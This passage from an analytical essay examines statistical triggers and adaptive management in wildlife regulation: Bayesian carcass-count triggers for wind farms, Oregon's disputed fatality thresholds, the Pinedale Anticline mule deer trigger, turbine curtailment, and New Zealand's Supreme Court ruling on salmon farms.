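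Bayes' rule then works backward from the carcasses to the rate. It needs a starting assumption, or prior, about which rates are plausible before anyone has searched. Dalthorp and Huso use a standard one proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which has little influence once there are some data. If $g$ is known, the result (the "posterior") is

$$P(\lambda \mid X) \propto \lambda^{X-1/2}\, e^{-3g\lambda}$$

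and the trigger fires when

$$P(\lambda \le \tau \mid X) < \alpha'$$

where $\alpha'$ is a separate significance level for this trigger. It fires, then, only when there is very little chance that the farm is keeping to its permitted rate.

In the example, $\tau$ is 2, $g$ is 0.3 and $\alpha'$ is 0.01. If a farm kills two animals a year, searchers should find an average of 3 × 0.3 × 2, or 1.8, carcasses in three years. If they find five, the simple estimate is 5/0.3, or about 17 deaths, nearly three times the six that the permit allows on average for that period. Dalthorp and Huso calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.98 to 14.6 deaths a year. The trigger does not fire because this range just includes 2. With six carcasses, the range is 2.59 to 16.2, so the trigger fires.

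Those published ranges correspond to a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. With the formula's prior instead, the lower ends are about 1.70 and 2.28. The probability that the farm is within its permitted rate is 2.0 percent after five carcasses and 0.5 percent after six, so the trigger still fires at six.

Five carcasses would be a worrying result, but the trigger does not fire at that number because Dalthorp and Huso want to avoid a "hair-trigger" that reacts to ordinary bad luck. As a result, the trigger often misses real harm. The table shows how often it would fire in any one three-year period, for a permit that allows two deaths a year. $\alpha'$ is 0.01 in the first three columns of percentages and 0.05 in the last.

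| True deaths per year | $g$ = 0.08 (fires at 3 carcasses) | $g$ = 0.3 (fires at 6) | $g$ = 0.8 (fires at 11) | $g$ = 0.3, $\alpha'$ = 0.05 (fires at 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (permitted) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 7% | 16% | 37% | 29% |
| 6 | 18% | 45% | 85% | 63% |

The top row gives the false alarm rate, and the other rows give the chance of catching a farm that kills two or three times as many animals as it should. Raising $\alpha'$ catches more of these farms but also causes more false alarms. Better searching catches more of them without adding false alarms, but it costs money.

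The trigger is checked every year, so a farm that exceeds the permitted rate without setting it off one year may set it off later, but false alarms also accumulate. In simulations with $\alpha'$ at 0.01 and $g$ at 0.08 after the third year, about 12 percent of farms set off the trigger exactly once in 30 years, whether they were killing at the permitted rate or 50 percent above it. A single firing is therefore weak evidence of which kind of farm it is. Repeated firings were much more common at the farms with the higher rate.

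Because one firing is weak evidence, the response can start small. Dalthorp and Huso suggest that the operator might search more intensively for a while or take a modest step to reduce deaths, and that a third firing might require full avoidance. They also list the option of raising the permitted number to match the actual deaths and having the company pay for more mitigation elsewhere. A permit that allows this protects the animals at that site much less than one that doesn't, even if both use the same formula.

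### Evidence for lifting a restriction

The reversion trigger states what evidence would allow an operator to drop a restriction. Suppose a restriction reduces deaths to a fraction $\rho$ of what they would otherwise be. If the farm kills $\lambda$ animals a year with the restriction in place, it would kill $\lambda/\rho$ without it. To stay within the permitted rate afterward, the farm must now be killing fewer than $\rho\tau$ a year. The trigger fires when

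$$P(\lambda < \rho\tau \mid X) > 1 - \alpha_r$$

where $X$ now counts all the carcasses found since the restriction began and $\alpha_r$ is this trigger's own significance level.

If a permit allows two deaths a year and a restriction halves deaths, the operator has to show that the farm is killing fewer than one a year under the restriction. That is hard to do with poor searches. With $\alpha_r$ at 0.1 and $g$ at 0.3, searchers would have to find no carcasses for five years, or for 17 years if $g$ were 0.08.

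A looser standard makes reversion quicker but riskier. When Dalthorp and Huso set $\alpha_r$ at 0.5, a sizable fraction of farms lifted restrictions they still needed, especially farms with permits for fewer than two deaths a year.

### Poor searches and disappointing mitigation

Low detection widens the range of possible totals and rates. A cautious long-term trigger then fires sooner, because the wider range of totals pushes $M^*$ above the limit sooner. The short-term trigger becomes less likely to fire, because the wider range of rates is more likely to include the permitted one. A company with only a short-term trigger therefore has a reason to search badly, while a company with a cautious long-term trigger has a reason to search well.

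Even with $\alpha$ at 0.5, better searching can spare a careful operator needless restrictions. Dalthorp and Huso simulated farms that were permitted one death every two years but caused half that many. The long-term trigger fired at some point in the 30 years at about half of these farms when $g$ was 0.08 after the third year, but at fewer than a tenth when $g$ stayed at 0.3. At farms that exceeded their permits, higher detection barely changed the average number of deaths but made the outcome depend less on luck.

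The timing of searches also matters. For the same low-risk farms, with $\alpha$ at 0.2, moderate searching every year ($g$ of 0.3) delayed the long-term trigger by more than 20 years on average compared with intensive searching one year in five ($g$ of 0.8, then no searching for four years). Part of the reason is that the occasional schedule averages a $g$ of only 0.16, so it finds fewer carcasses overall.

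In these simulations $g$ is known exactly, but real operators estimate it from a few dozen planted carcasses. If they overestimate $g$, they will underestimate deaths, and all three triggers will be too lenient.

Mitigation can also fall short, and this does the most damage when a trigger fires early. Suppose a farm has a permit for eight deaths a year, or 240 over 30 years, but kills 24 a year. The long-term trigger should fire after about ten years. If the restrictions that follow are meant to prevent all deaths but let an eighth of them continue, the farm kills three a year, or 60 more over the remaining 20 years, and finishes about 25 percent over its limit. Dalthorp and Huso found an overshoot of this size even with $\alpha$ at 0.2.

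The staged responses to the short-term trigger work better when a measure fails. In one set of simulations, the first two steps did nothing to reduce deaths. At farms killing more animals than allowed, the trigger kept firing until the third step, full avoidance, took effect, and total deaths ended well below the limit. When the early steps worked, total deaths were higher and closer to the limit, and farms operated for longer before facing full avoidance. The plan therefore protected the animals without anyone having to know in advance whether the milder measures would work, and the operator bore the consequences if they didn't. This is a good reason to write the next step into a trigger as well as the first.

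### How bad is each kind of mistake?

A regulator can use statistics to work out how often a trigger will produce false alarms and how often it will miss harm. But any choice of significance level also implies a judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one missed harm, and the regulator can't get that judgment from statistics.

Suppose a regulator wants to act whenever they expect waiting to do more harm than acting. A long-term trigger with $\alpha$ at 0.5 acts when the farm is more likely than not to have exceeded its limit, which makes sense if missing an excess is as bad as a false alarm. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, it acts once that probability reaches 20 percent, as if missing an excess were four times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1, the ratio is nine to one. By contrast, the short-term trigger with $\alpha'$ at 0.01 acts only when the farm is at least 99 percent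 likely to be over its permitted rate, as if a false alarm were 99 times as bad as missing an excess.

That ratio somewhat exaggerates the leniency, because the short-term trigger is tested again every year and the long-term trigger serves as a backup. Still, a 1 percent significance level reflects a strong preference for letting the turbines run, even though it can look like neutral scientific caution. Dalthorp and Huso acknowledge this openly and don't recommend specific levels, which they expect companies and government to negotiate.

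The right level also depends on what the regulator is trying to protect. If the same species lives around a hundred wind farms, $\alpha$ at 0.5 may be enough, because farms that stay under their limits will roughly offset those that go over. If a small population lives around a single farm, no other farms can offset the harm when that farm goes over its limit.

### Where does the permitted number come from?

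Dalthorp and Huso take the permitted number of deaths as given, so their triggers can only be as protective as that number. Regulators set it in several ways, and many permits start from a prediction. A model of collision risk estimates how many animals the project will kill, the company agrees to compensate for that many, and the estimate becomes the legal limit. Monitoring against such a limit is useful for learning whether the prediction was right, but it doesn't show whether the species can withstand the losses.

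A limit based on what a population can bear needs data on the population itself. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act contains a simple formula for whales, dolphins and seals:

$$\text{limit} = N_{\min} \times \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\max} \times F$$

Here $N_{\min}$ is a cautious estimate of the population, $R_{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which it could grow, and $F$ is a "recovery factor" between 0.1 and 1 that adds caution. For a dolphin population cautiously estimated at 10,000, with a maximum growth rate of 4 percent and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 100 human-caused deaths a year. US regulators also set population-wide limits for eagles. They can't set them for most bats because the size of those populations is unknown.

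Oregon has relied instead on what was typical at other wind farms. Its Energy Facility Siting Council, which approves large wind farms, adopted "thresholds of concern" in 2006 and has since applied them to most of the wind farms it oversees, including those at Wheatridge.

| Animals | Threshold (deaths per megawatt per year) | Equivalent for a 100-megawatt farm |
|---|---|---|
| Birds of prey | 0.09 | 9 |
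| Birds of prey of special concern, such as golden eagles | 0.06 | 6 |
| Grassland birds | 0.59 | 59 |
| Other birds the state lists as sensitive | 0.20 | 20 |
| Bats | 2.50 | 250 |

The Council's fatality thresholds came from monitoring at Stateline, an earlier Oregon wind farm, according to *Wheatridge Renewable Energy Facility East Fatality Thresholds* (Taylor, Bensted and Garvin, 2025), a memo written for the operator of a newer Wheatridge farm. The memo quotes the Council's admission that the thresholds "have a very limited scientific basis". Because the thresholds are rates per megawatt, they don't cap total deaths as the industry grows.

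If deaths exceed a threshold, the plan for the first Wheatridge farm requires the operator only to consult two state agencies, which then decide whether to require mitigation. Acceptable mitigation includes donations to wildlife rehabilitators. The plan compares the average estimate for the year with the threshold and leaves no margin for uncertainty, much as if $\alpha$ were 0.5. It also requires at least three carcasses in a group before anyone calculates a rate. Seven deaths among birds of prey of special concern would exceed the threshold at a 100-megawatt farm, but if $g$ were 0.3, searchers would find fewer than three of them about 65 percent of the time, and no one would have an estimate showing that the farm was over the threshold.

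### The dispute over Oregon's numbers

In June 2024, when the Council amended its approval for the newer farm, Wheatridge East, it found the old thresholds too lenient and ordered an update. In a 2023 review by E. W. Jansen of 55 studies at wind farms in Oregon and Washington, the median farm killed 0.77 bats per megawatt per year, less than a third of what the threshold allowed.

The operator, a subsidiary of NextEra Energy, wanted different thresholds. Taylor and colleagues analyzed nine studies done since 2018 and proposed setting each threshold at the 75th percentile, the level that a quarter of the results exceed.

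| Deaths per megawatt per year | 2006 threshold | Median of recent studies | Mean of recent studies | Proposed threshold (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds of prey | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Bats | 2.50 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 3.52 |

An order to tighten the thresholds would therefore have loosened them, raising the one for bats by 41 percent and the one for birds of prey to more than three times its old level. The figure for birds of prey is also based on only four results.

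Clark (2025) explains in *Wheatridge Renewable Energy Facility East*, a report by the state's energy department to the Council, that state officials did not think this was what the Council had asked for. They first proposed the medians from Jansen's review. The company objected that the older studies in the review had undercounted deaths. Taylor and colleagues point out that many of those studies lasted less than a year, most did not correct for carcasses outside the searched area, and some used small birds as stand-ins for bats, although bat carcasses usually disappear sooner. All these errors would make the old estimates of death rates too low.

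The parties eventually agreed to keep the 2006 thresholds until someone could do a fuller analysis, but they improved the measurement. Searchers at Wheatridge East would look for carcasses every week instead of every two weeks in spring, summer and fall, and could also walk lines six meters apart. In July 2025, the Energy Facility Siting Council voted unanimously for the amended plan and asked staff to return with a formal proposal on the thresholds (*Meeting Minutes*, 2025). That November, Goebel, Thompson and Clark proposed a committee of state, federal and tribal agencies to review the thresholds over about 12 months (*Request for authorization to form a Technical Advisory Committee on Wind-Wildlife Conflicts*, 2025).

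Better statistical analysis could settle part of this dispute. Taylor and colleagues suggest reanalyzing the old carcass counts with modern methods where the data are good enough, which would help show whether a typical farm kills closer to 0.77 or 1.95 bats per megawatt. The company is probably right that the older figures are too low, but nobody has established by how much.

Choosing between a median and a 75th percentile as the threshold is a value judgment. Taylor and colleagues argue that a median would send at least half of all wind farms to a review without any sign that bat populations were suffering. But nobody can count the bats, so we would expect to lack such evidence even if they were, and Goebel and colleagues cite growing evidence that turbines may be contributing to declines in hoary and silver-haired bats. The case for sparing most farms would also be stronger if going over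 the threshold meant shutting down, rather than a review, which is a mild consequence.

A percentile threshold also rises when harm rises everywhere. Taylor and colleagues see an advantage in a "living" threshold, updated as new studies come in. But if every wind farm began killing twice as many bats, the threshold would eventually double, and the same quarter of farms would exceed it. A fixed number avoids this problem, which is the same one Pauly described in fish stocks.

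The choice of threshold affects how far an operator must reduce deaths, as a case at Stateline itself shows. *Stateline Wind Project Bat Fatality Mitigation* (Clark, 2026) reports that after the operator fitted larger rotors to one part of the wind farm, monitoring put bat deaths there at 5.12 per megawatt per year. (The operator's own *Stateline Wind Project Bat Mitigation Attachment 1 Curtailment Proposal* (2026) gives 5.86.) The operator, another NextEra subsidiary, proposed to stop the turbines in light winds, mainly from July to October, and expected this to lower the rate to 2.49, just under the threshold of 2.50. Starting from 5.12, a threshold at the 75th percentile would have required a reduction of only 31 percent, and one at the median from Jansen's review would have required 85 percent.

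## What happens when a trigger fires?

When bat deaths at Stateline exceeded Oregon's threshold, the operator proposed to run its turbines differently. A trigger at the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming has fired at least four times since 2009, and none of the responses on record changed the drilling. Biologists have counted the field's deer in most winters since 2001, so we can check both how well the trigger worked and how people responded.

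### A trigger for mule deer

The Anticline is 198,000 acres of sagebrush, mostly federal land, above one of the country's richest gas deposits. Mule deer from the Sublette herd spend the winter on a part of it called the Mesa. The Bureau of Land Management, which is in charge of the federal land, adopted an adaptive management plan for the gas field in 2000, its first for oil and gas, according to High Country News. By October 2005, biologists had concluded that deer numbers on the Mesa had declined significantly since development began (Pinedale Online, *Sublette Mule Deer Report released*, 2005). By 2007, roads and well pads had replaced 1,520 acres of habitat there (Pinedale Online, *Deer study summarized*, 2009).

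In 2008 the Bureau approved 4,399 more wells and lifted its restrictions on winter drilling. In return, the companies agreed to cluster their wells, to replace up to 165,000 truck trips a year with a pipeline, and to leave 64 percent of the area alone for five years. They also promised to pay into a $36 million fund for monitoring and mitigation.

The 2008 plan included a trigger for the deer. Sawyer and Nielson (2016), in *Mule Deer Monitoring in the Pinedale Anticline Project Area*, explain that a 15 percent decline on the Mesa in any year, relative to the whole Sublette herd, would require mitigation. In symbols, the trigger fires when

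$$\frac{M_t - M_0}{M_0} - \frac{R_t - R_0}{R_0} \le -0.15$$

where $M$ is the number of deer on the Mesa, $R$ is the number in the reference herd, $t$ is the current winter and 0 is the baseline. This is a before-after-control-impact comparison in percentages, with the reference herd as the control. The table shows selected winters, using figures from Sawyer and Nielson, from Gold (2020), in *Pinedale Anticline Project Area 2020 Annual Mule Deer Update*, and, for 2021–22, from the local newspaper, the Pinedale Roundup.

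| Winter | Deer on the Mesa | Change from baseline | Change in reference herd | Difference (points) | Fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 5,228 | – | – | – | No trigger yet |
| Baseline (average of 2004–05 and 2005–06) | 2,856 | – | – | – | – |
| 2008–09 | 3,850 | +35% | +11% | +24 | No |
| 2009–10 | 2,088 | −27% | +2% | −29 | Yes |
| 2010–11 | 2,318 | −19% | −3% | −16 | Yes |
| 2011–12 | 2,553 | −11% | −15% | +4 | No |
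| 2015–16 | 3,030 | +6% | +24% | −18 | Left blank |
| 2017–18 | 1,495 | −48% | −28% | −20 | Yes |
| 2019–20 | 2,435 | −15% | −14% | −1 | No |
| 2021–22 | 1,787 | −37% | −10% | −27 | Yes |

(For 2009–10, Sawyer and Nielson print a difference of −25, but their own figures give −29. The newspaper printed 17 instead of 27 for 2021–22. Neither slip changes the verdict.)

### What was wrong with the design?

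The choice of baseline mattered most. Biologists had counted 5,228 deer on the Mesa in 2001–02, but the plan measured change from an average of 2,856, which was 45 percent lower. If the Bureau had used the first two winters of counts instead of the fourth and fifth, the trigger would have fired in 12 of the 13 winters from 2003–04 to 2015–16, including five before it actually first fired. Because the plan used the later baseline, it did not count the deer lost in the early years of drilling as part of the decline.

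The reference herd also included the Mesa deer, which made up about 12 percent of the herd. The project office had asked Sawyer and Nielson to make this comparison, but they objected because any effect of the gas field would also lower the reference. The overlap hides only part of a decline. If drilling removed 17 percent of the Mesa deer and no others, the reference herd would shrink by 2 percent and the measured decline would be 15 percent.

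A larger problem was that the rule compared counts from single winters, which had wide margins of error. The standard error was 325 deer for the 2009–10 count and about 225 for the baseline. The true change behind the measured fall of 768 deer that first set off the trigger could have been anywhere from no fall to a fall of about 1,540. If the number of deer had never changed, sampling error alone would have produced an apparent fall of 15 percent in roughly one winter in ten. If the number had fallen by exactly 15 percent, the trigger would have missed the decline about half the time. State biologists estimated the size of the reference herd with a model and published no margin of error.

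The measurements changed too. In 2013 the state adopted a new population model, which lowered the reference baseline from 27,254 deer to 24,165. The following year it enlarged the herd's official area to include about 4,000 more deer but left the baseline unchanged. This made the reference herd look 17 percent bigger, which is more than the threshold. In 2018 biologists switched from counting the Mesa deer from helicopters to using infrared cameras on aircraft, and that winter's count was about half the previous winter's.

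The late baseline favored the gas companies by making the trigger less likely to fire, but the enlarged herd made it more likely to fire. Without the 4,000 added deer, the difference for 2017–18 would shrink from 20 points to about 3, and the one for 2021–22 from 27 to about 11. The added deer had probably also declined by then, which would make the corrected differences somewhat larger. So the two most recent firings may have resulted more from a redrawn boundary than from the gas field.

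In 2015–16 the Mesa had more deer than at the baseline, but the reference herd had apparently grown by 24 percent, so the Mesa was 18 percentage points behind. Sawyer and Nielson left the verdict for that winter blank, while Gold's later table has a "no" and a difference of −14. The tables disagree because Sawyer and Nielson put the reference herd at 29,976 deer and Gold put it at 28,976. One of these figures is probably a typing error, and that one digit determined whether the trigger had fired. Without the 4,000 added deer, the Mesa was only about one point behind.

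### Did the gas field cause the decline?

Sawyer and Nielson preferred to fit a trend line through all the counts, because one odd winter affects it less. They found that deer on the Mesa declined by 36 percent over 15 years, compared with 16 percent for the whole herd. They also had a better control, a nearby winter range called Ryegrass-Soapholes with no gas development. Collared deer there rarely mixed with the Mesa deer during the surveys, and the number of deer on that range showed no significant trend.

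That comparison is weaker than it looks because the control counts at Ryegrass-Soapholes began only in 2006, after most of the loss on the Mesa. They can't show what would have happened to the Mesa deer in the years when their numbers fell fastest. Over the same ten winters as the control counts, a simple trend line through the Mesa counts falls by about 60 deer a year, but this decline is not statistically significant either.

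Other evidence does implicate drilling. Sawyer and colleagues had found in earlier studies that deer avoided the well pads and so lost the use of more land than the pads covered. *Integrating climate and anthropogenic dynamics can inform multifaceted management for declining mule deer populations* (Hayes, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40 years of data from 37 populations across Wyoming. Populations with more oil and gas development on their winter range raised fewer young. Drought and cold winters also reduced the number of young, and the type of vegetation mattered about twice as much as either energy development or climate. Gas development probably contributed to the decline on the Mesa, but nobody can say how much.

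### Fertilizer instead of fewer wells

The Bureau presented its response to the first firing at a public meeting in Pinedale in February 2011, about a year after the count. High Country News reports that the Bureau proposed to fertilize the sagebrush, thin it by machine and sow new plants. It proposed no change to the drilling.

Shane DeForest, who managed the Bureau's local office, argued that mitigation is meant to lessen an impact and isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. He said the agency had no target for the number of deer on the Mesa, and he promised not to stop winter drilling until the Bureau had thoroughly tested every other treatment. Rollin Sparrowe, a wildlife biologist on the board of a hunting and fishing group, replied that the Bureau was continuing with measures that had already failed. Richard Whitley, who used to work on adaptive management for the Bureau, said, "You can't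 call it adaptive management if you reach indicators and refuse to change."

DeForest had a point about the wording. The plan's promise was mitigation from a list of options, and fertilizing sagebrush is a kind of mitigation. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2011. But the critics had the better argument about its purpose. Without a target, nobody can tell whether the mitigation is enough, and a promise to try everything else first can postpone a change in drilling indefinitely.

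The Bureau did test one of its treatments. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *Monitoring and Mitigation Project Summary* (2020), the project office spent about $88,000 fertilizing nearly 1,500 acres in 2010 and 2011, and then almost as much again to find out whether it had worked. The fertilizer may have made the sagebrush grow more, but it did not make the plants more nutritious and may have made them less so. The summary lists no fertilizing after that, so the office seems to have learned from the result. The office spent most of its money on other projects. It put $6 million toward conserving about 19,000 acres of ranchland along the Green River and smaller sums toward rebuilding fences so that deer could cross them. A set of habitat treatments for the deer, designed in 2013 and 2014, did not begin until 2016.

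These projects may well have helped some deer. Hayes and colleagues found that restoring habitat sometimes increased the number of young, but that the effect varied with the treatment, the habitat and the time since the work. Such varied results are a poor basis for assuming that restoration will offset the effects of new wells.

### The later firings

The trigger fired for the third time after the harsh winter of 2016–17, which killed about 35 percent of the adult deer and 90 percent of the fawns. Biologists had flown their survey in January 2017, before most of the deaths, so they did not detect the losses until the following winter. At a public meeting in April 2018, state and federal officials could not say definitely what mitigation would follow, the Pinedale Roundup reported. When a resident asked which earlier measures had succeeded, Brandon Scurlock of the state's wildlife agency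 listed fence changes and sagebrush mowing and said, "I don't know how to measure success."

In February 2022 the survey found 1,787 deer, and the trigger fired again. A member of the project's board asked what would happen next, and a state biologist said the agencies would continue with projects they had already planned. The companies had begun 66 new wells that year, and the fees from those wells paid for some of the mitigation.

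Another severe winter followed. Most of the deaths again came after the February flights, according to the Pinedale Roundup's *PAPO's wildlife grants shift with updates*, and about two-thirds of the collared deer in the worst-hit part of the Anticline died. The board put more money into monitoring deer and pronghorn. It also decided to survey pygmy rabbits and prairie dogs every five years instead of every year, which officials described as adaptive management. The rabbit counts had been stable, so the decision was reasonable. But the plan's 15 percent trigger for rabbits applies to any year, and it can't fire in years without a survey.

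The Sublette herd has since partly recovered. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Wyoming Range and Sublette mule deer update* estimates the herd at 22,437 deer after the 2025 hunting season, 18 percent more than the year before. That estimate covers the entire herd, so it does not show how the Mesa deer are doing.

### When monitoring changed how turbines ran

Wind farms provide more encouraging examples because their operators have a cheap and effective way to respond, called curtailment. An operator raises the cut-in speed, the wind speed at which a turbine starts generating, and keeps the blades almost still below it. This can save many bats with little loss of power, because most bats fly in light winds, when turbines generate little.

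Edward Arnett and colleagues tested curtailment at the Casselman wind farm in Pennsylvania in 2008 and 2009. Each night they randomly chose which turbines would run normally and which would wait for stronger winds. Curtailment reduced bat deaths by 44 to 93 percent and annual output by less than 1 percent. In 2024 Michael Whitby and colleagues pooled a decade of North American trials. They estimated that a cut-in speed of 5.0 meters per second prevents 62 percent of bat deaths on average, with an uncertainty range of 54 to 69 percent, and that each further meter per second reduces the remaining deaths by about a third.

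The Kaheawa wind farm on the Hawaiian island of Maui adopted curtailment after its estimated bat deaths rose. Its permit, issued in 2006 for 20 years, initially allowed a take of 20 Hawaiian hoary bats, an endangered subspecies. Kaheawa Wind Power's *Kaheawa I Habitat Conservation Plan Annual Report* (2015) records that searchers had found only eight dead bats in nine years. But searchers miss most of the bats that die there. In trials with dead rats in place of bats, they found 79 percent of the rats on bare ground and 8 percent of those among shrubs. After correcting for missed carcasses, the company estimated a take of 29 bats. It used an 80 percent credibility level, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.2 in Dalthorp and Huso's long-term trigger.

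On July 29, 2014, the company began stopping the turbines at night in winds below 5.0 meters per second, and six days later it raised the cutoff to 5.5. The restriction applies from mid-February to mid-December. The company lists it under adaptive management without tying it to a particular threshold, so the decision may have been voluntary rather than the result of a trigger. The monitoring also led the company to ask, at the same time, for permission to kill more bats, and the company offered mitigation for another 30.

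Searchers at Kaheawa found no dead bats in the year curtailment began, but this is weak evidence that it worked. They had been finding about one a year, and at that rate they would find none in 37 percent of years by chance. The evidence for curtailment there comes mainly from the experiments at other sites.

SeaGen, a tidal turbine in Northern Ireland, had a much faster trigger. Marine Current Turbines installed it in 2008 in the narrow entrance to Strangford Lough, a sea inlet protected partly for its harbor seals. Nobody knew whether the rotors would hit the seals, so regulators required the company to watch for them and stop the turbine whenever one came too close. Observers did this at first, and later sonar operators did. As monitoring found no major harm, the regulators reduced the shutdown distance in stages from 200 meters to less than 50, loosening the restriction in response to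 evidence, as in a reversion trigger.

SeaGen's shutdown rule protected seals, but because the turbine stopped whenever one approached, the company could not learn how often seals would avoid moving blades on their own. Regulators elsewhere still had to guess at the collision risk when they considered larger groups of turbines. At Casselman, by contrast, the researchers left some turbines running normally each night. Bats died at those turbines, but the results have helped other wind farms prevent many more deaths.

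The wind and tidal companies had easier responses available than the gas companies did, so their conduct doesn't show that they were more conscientious. A wind farm loses little revenue by curtailing its turbines on calm nights, whereas a ban on winter drilling would idle rigs for months. Operators can also start and stop curtailment within minutes and measure its effect within a season, while sagebrush takes years to respond. For the provider of a hosted AI model, restricting a single feature is similar to curtailing turbines, but withdrawing its main product would be more like halting drilling.

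### How often does adaptive management succeed?

The wider record of adaptive management is discouraging. In 1997 Carl Walters, one of the founders of the approach, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts in which he had taken part. Only seven had led to large management experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. By 2007 he knew of more than 100 attempts. Most had never led to an experiment, and those that had usually had serious monitoring problems.

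In 2013, Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer systematically searched the scientific literature on biodiversity and ecosystems and sorted the articles that mentioned adaptive management.

| Stage of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles the search identified | 1,336 |
| Articles that claimed to put adaptive management into practice | 61 |
| Separate projects described in those articles | 54 |
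| Projects with published monitoring data | 13 |

Fewer than 5 percent of the articles described an attempt at adaptive management, and about a quarter of the projects, 13 in all, had data. Even those 13 varied widely in whether they used a conceptual model, continued monitoring or compared alternative actions.

Neither review measures how often triggers work. Walters drew on cases he knew, and he counted a program as a failure if it never ran a deliberate experiment. By that standard, a contingency plan that saved a species would also fail. Westgate and colleagues counted published articles, so they would have missed agencies that managed adaptively without writing about it in a journal. It would be more useful here to know how many triggers fired, how many of those led to the promised action, and whether the action helped. The Pinedale record provides the first two numbers for one gas field,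 and only because the agencies published their counts every year.

### Why does it fail?

Pinedale's technique was certainly poor, but that doesn't fully explain what happened, because the trigger still fired in 2009–10 and drilling continued. A better baseline would have made the trigger fire sooner and more often, but it would not have obliged the Bureau to respond differently.

Walters gave more weight to cost, because large experiments need far more monitoring than agencies normally pay for. Monitoring costs do not explain Pinedale well either, since the project office budgeted only about $1 million of a $36 million fund for eight winters of deer monitoring. The response would have been the expensive part, because halting winter drilling would have cost the companies revenue and the government royalties.

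Walters's other two explanations are that officials are unwilling to admit uncertainty and that programs lack someone prepared to do the hard work of getting them started. Johnson and Pine develop this argument in *Governing for Learning*. They think failure is a predictable result of how agencies reward their staff. An official who says that a policy might be wrong invites criticism from politicians and the public, and one who later changes course seems to concede a mistake. Agencies tend to promote people who avoid both. Outside groups can add to the problem. On the Missouri River, some members of an official advisory committee also worked outside it to restrict the recovery measures it was considering.

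This explanation fits DeForest's position at Pinedale better than the technical one does, but it is harder to test. Johnson and Pine rely on their own experience and published cases and present no data, and almost any failure can be attributed to an institution's unwillingness to learn. Their theory also has to account for the mallard program, which Johnson helped to develop and which has updated its models every year since 1995 inside an ordinary federal agency. One likely reason is that the Fish and Wildlife Service has to set new hunting rules every year anyway, so changing them does not mean admitting an error.

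The Bureau's position was different because it had already given up most of its power to decide. Whitley pointed out that it had issued leases and permits with few restrictions before it adopted the plan, which left it "in a tough spot" when the deer declined. A change in staff attitudes would not have restored that power. This explanation is more useful than a general complaint about bureaucracy because anyone can check before a project starts what the agency will still be able to change.

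Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer that question in writing before they call anything adaptive management. Agencies would also have to say whether the decision recurs, whether the parties can agree on measurable objectives, and whether monitoring can distinguish between competing predictions. Pinedale would have done badly, since it had no target for the deer and its manager had ruled out the main change in operations until everything else had been tried. Johnson and Pine expect this screening to eliminate most of the programs that are adaptive in name only. But they would have a senior manager at the same agency approve the answers, and they also write that senior managers have the most to lose from candor. The screening would be more credible if someone outside the agency had to approve the answers.

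## When do courts accept a promise to adjust later?

Johnson and Pine would let a senior manager decide whether a program qualifies as adaptive management, but when opponents sue, a judge has to decide. Before a project starts, the judge may have to rule on whether a promise to monitor and adjust justifies letting it go ahead. Once monitoring has shown harm, the question may instead be whether anyone can hold the agency to that promise.

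An agency's promises can win support for a project long before the agency has to keep them. Colorado's wildlife agency objected to new mountain bike trails near Rabbit Ears Pass because of the risk to elk. According to KUNC's *Forest Service changes to Rabbit Ears Pass mountain bike project have wildlife advocates hopping mad* (2025), the state agency withdrew its objection in November 2024, after the US Forest Service agreed to an initial wildlife study, phased construction and annual monitoring. In April 2025 the Forest Service changed the project in its final decision, which angered wildlife advocates.

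### Salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds

In 2011 New Zealand King Salmon applied to build nine salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sea inlets on the South Island. Salmon farms add nitrogen to the water, and enough of it could make the Sounds eutrophic, or overloaded with nutrients. The Board of Inquiry hearing the application called that outcome an ecological disaster. Most experts thought it unlikely, but they agreed there was too little data on the existing water quality, and nobody had modeled the farms at their maximum feed levels. The board still approved four farms, subject to detailed adaptive management conditions, and a group called Sustain Our Sounds appealed.

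The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014) used the case to explain when a developer may rely on adaptive management instead of waiting for more evidence. Existing evidence must give reasonable assurance that the approach will reduce the uncertainty and manage the remaining risk, so a developer cannot rely on trial and error alone.

A proposal that meets this threshold can still be rejected. Decision-makers must weigh how serious the harm could be, how important the activity is, how much is uncertain, and how far adaptive management would reduce both the risk and the uncertainty. The court called this last factor the vital one and judged it by four requirements.

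| Requirement | What the conditions provided | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good baseline information | One to two years of monitoring, and no construction until the local council approves the results | The board did not have these data when it gave its approval |
| Effective monitoring | Yearly reports by an independent person, reviewed by an expert panel and approved by the council | Opponents doubted that it would work in practice |
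| Thresholds that prompt action before the damage is serious | Less feed, or fewer fish, if the farm exceeds its limits | Numerical limits for water quality, which the panel would review later |
| Harm that people can remedy before it becomes irreversible | Restrictions that last until the farm complies again | An explicit finding that the harm could be reversed |

The company also had to expand in stages. At Waitata, the largest of the farms still in dispute, it could start with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year and add no more than 1,000 tonnes at a time. Before each increase, it had to spend at least three years at the current level, comply with every environmental limit, show no statistically significant rise in enrichment from the previous year, and get the council's approval. Reaching the ceiling of 6,000 tonnes would therefore take at least nine years. Comparing enrichment only with the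 previous year can miss a slow rise, but the fixed limits give some protection.

The court unanimously dismissed the appeal, according to its press summary, *Sustain Our Sounds Inc v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Ltd* (2014). By then the dispute concerned only three farms, because the court had ruled against the fourth in a parallel case.

The court was more lenient in applying its requirements than in stating them. It inferred from the board's general acceptance of the conditions that the harm was reversible. It said the board could lawfully assume that the company and the council would carry out the measures properly. It also accepted water-quality triggers that did not yet have numbers. The board had a sensible reason to wait, because nutrient levels in the Sounds vary so much that any number chosen without a baseline would have been a guess. Its objectives also limited what the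 panel and the council could choose. But the 1,221 submissions to the board's eight-week hearing could not address the most important numbers, because nobody had proposed them yet.

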